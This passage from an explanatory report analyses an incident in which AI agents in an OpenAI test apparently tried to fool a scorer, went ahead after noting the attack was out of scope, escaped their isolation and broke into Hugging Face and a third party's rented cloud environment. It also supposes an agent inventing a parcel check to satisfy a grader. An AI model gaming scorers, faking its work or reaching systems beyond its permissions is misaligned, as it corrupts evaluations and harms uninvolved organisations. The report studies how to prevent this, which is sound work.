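Guarding the answers more closely and writing new questions would have made sense if the agents had been after answers, but would do little about agents that already had the answers and were trying to satisfy a scorer. For those agents, OpenAI would do better to remove the impossible tasks, give credit for correctly reporting that a task can't be done, and keep the scoring system out of reach. OpenAI could also tell agents exactly how the scoring works. In July, that might have prevented the attack, but the agents could then have submitted their calculated strings, which would have made the test results worthless. OpenAI would therefore also need a better scorer.

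A more strongly worded instruction probably wouldn't have stopped the agents that went ahead after noting that the attack was out of scope.

The motive also affects which future situations people should worry about. Agents can steal answers only where answers exist, mostly in tests, but they could try to fool a scorer in any job where an automated check judges their work and they can't pass it honestly. Suppose the lamp shop had another model grade its refund agent on how thorough each investigation looked in the log. If the carrier's records were missing, the agent would have a reason to invent a parcel check. Agents may also attack a company that has nothing they need. They attacked Hugging Face largely on a guess, and the investigators report no sign that they found a way to fool the scorer there.

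Containment is necessary whatever the motive was. OpenAI meant to isolate these agents and failed. Closing the routes between the agents and limiting their permissions would have protected Hugging Face equally well whether they were seeking answers, looking for clues about scoring, or only copying their peers. That protection would not have depended on GPT-5.6 Sol reading the transcripts correctly.

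The motive doesn't affect what OpenAI owes Hugging Face either. Hugging Face needs to know what the agents reached and copied, and it has a strong claim to OpenAI's help with the repairs and the cost. The agents also broke into a cloud computing environment rented by someone else and used it as a base for the attack. That customer had even less to do with the test and needs the same information about its own environment.
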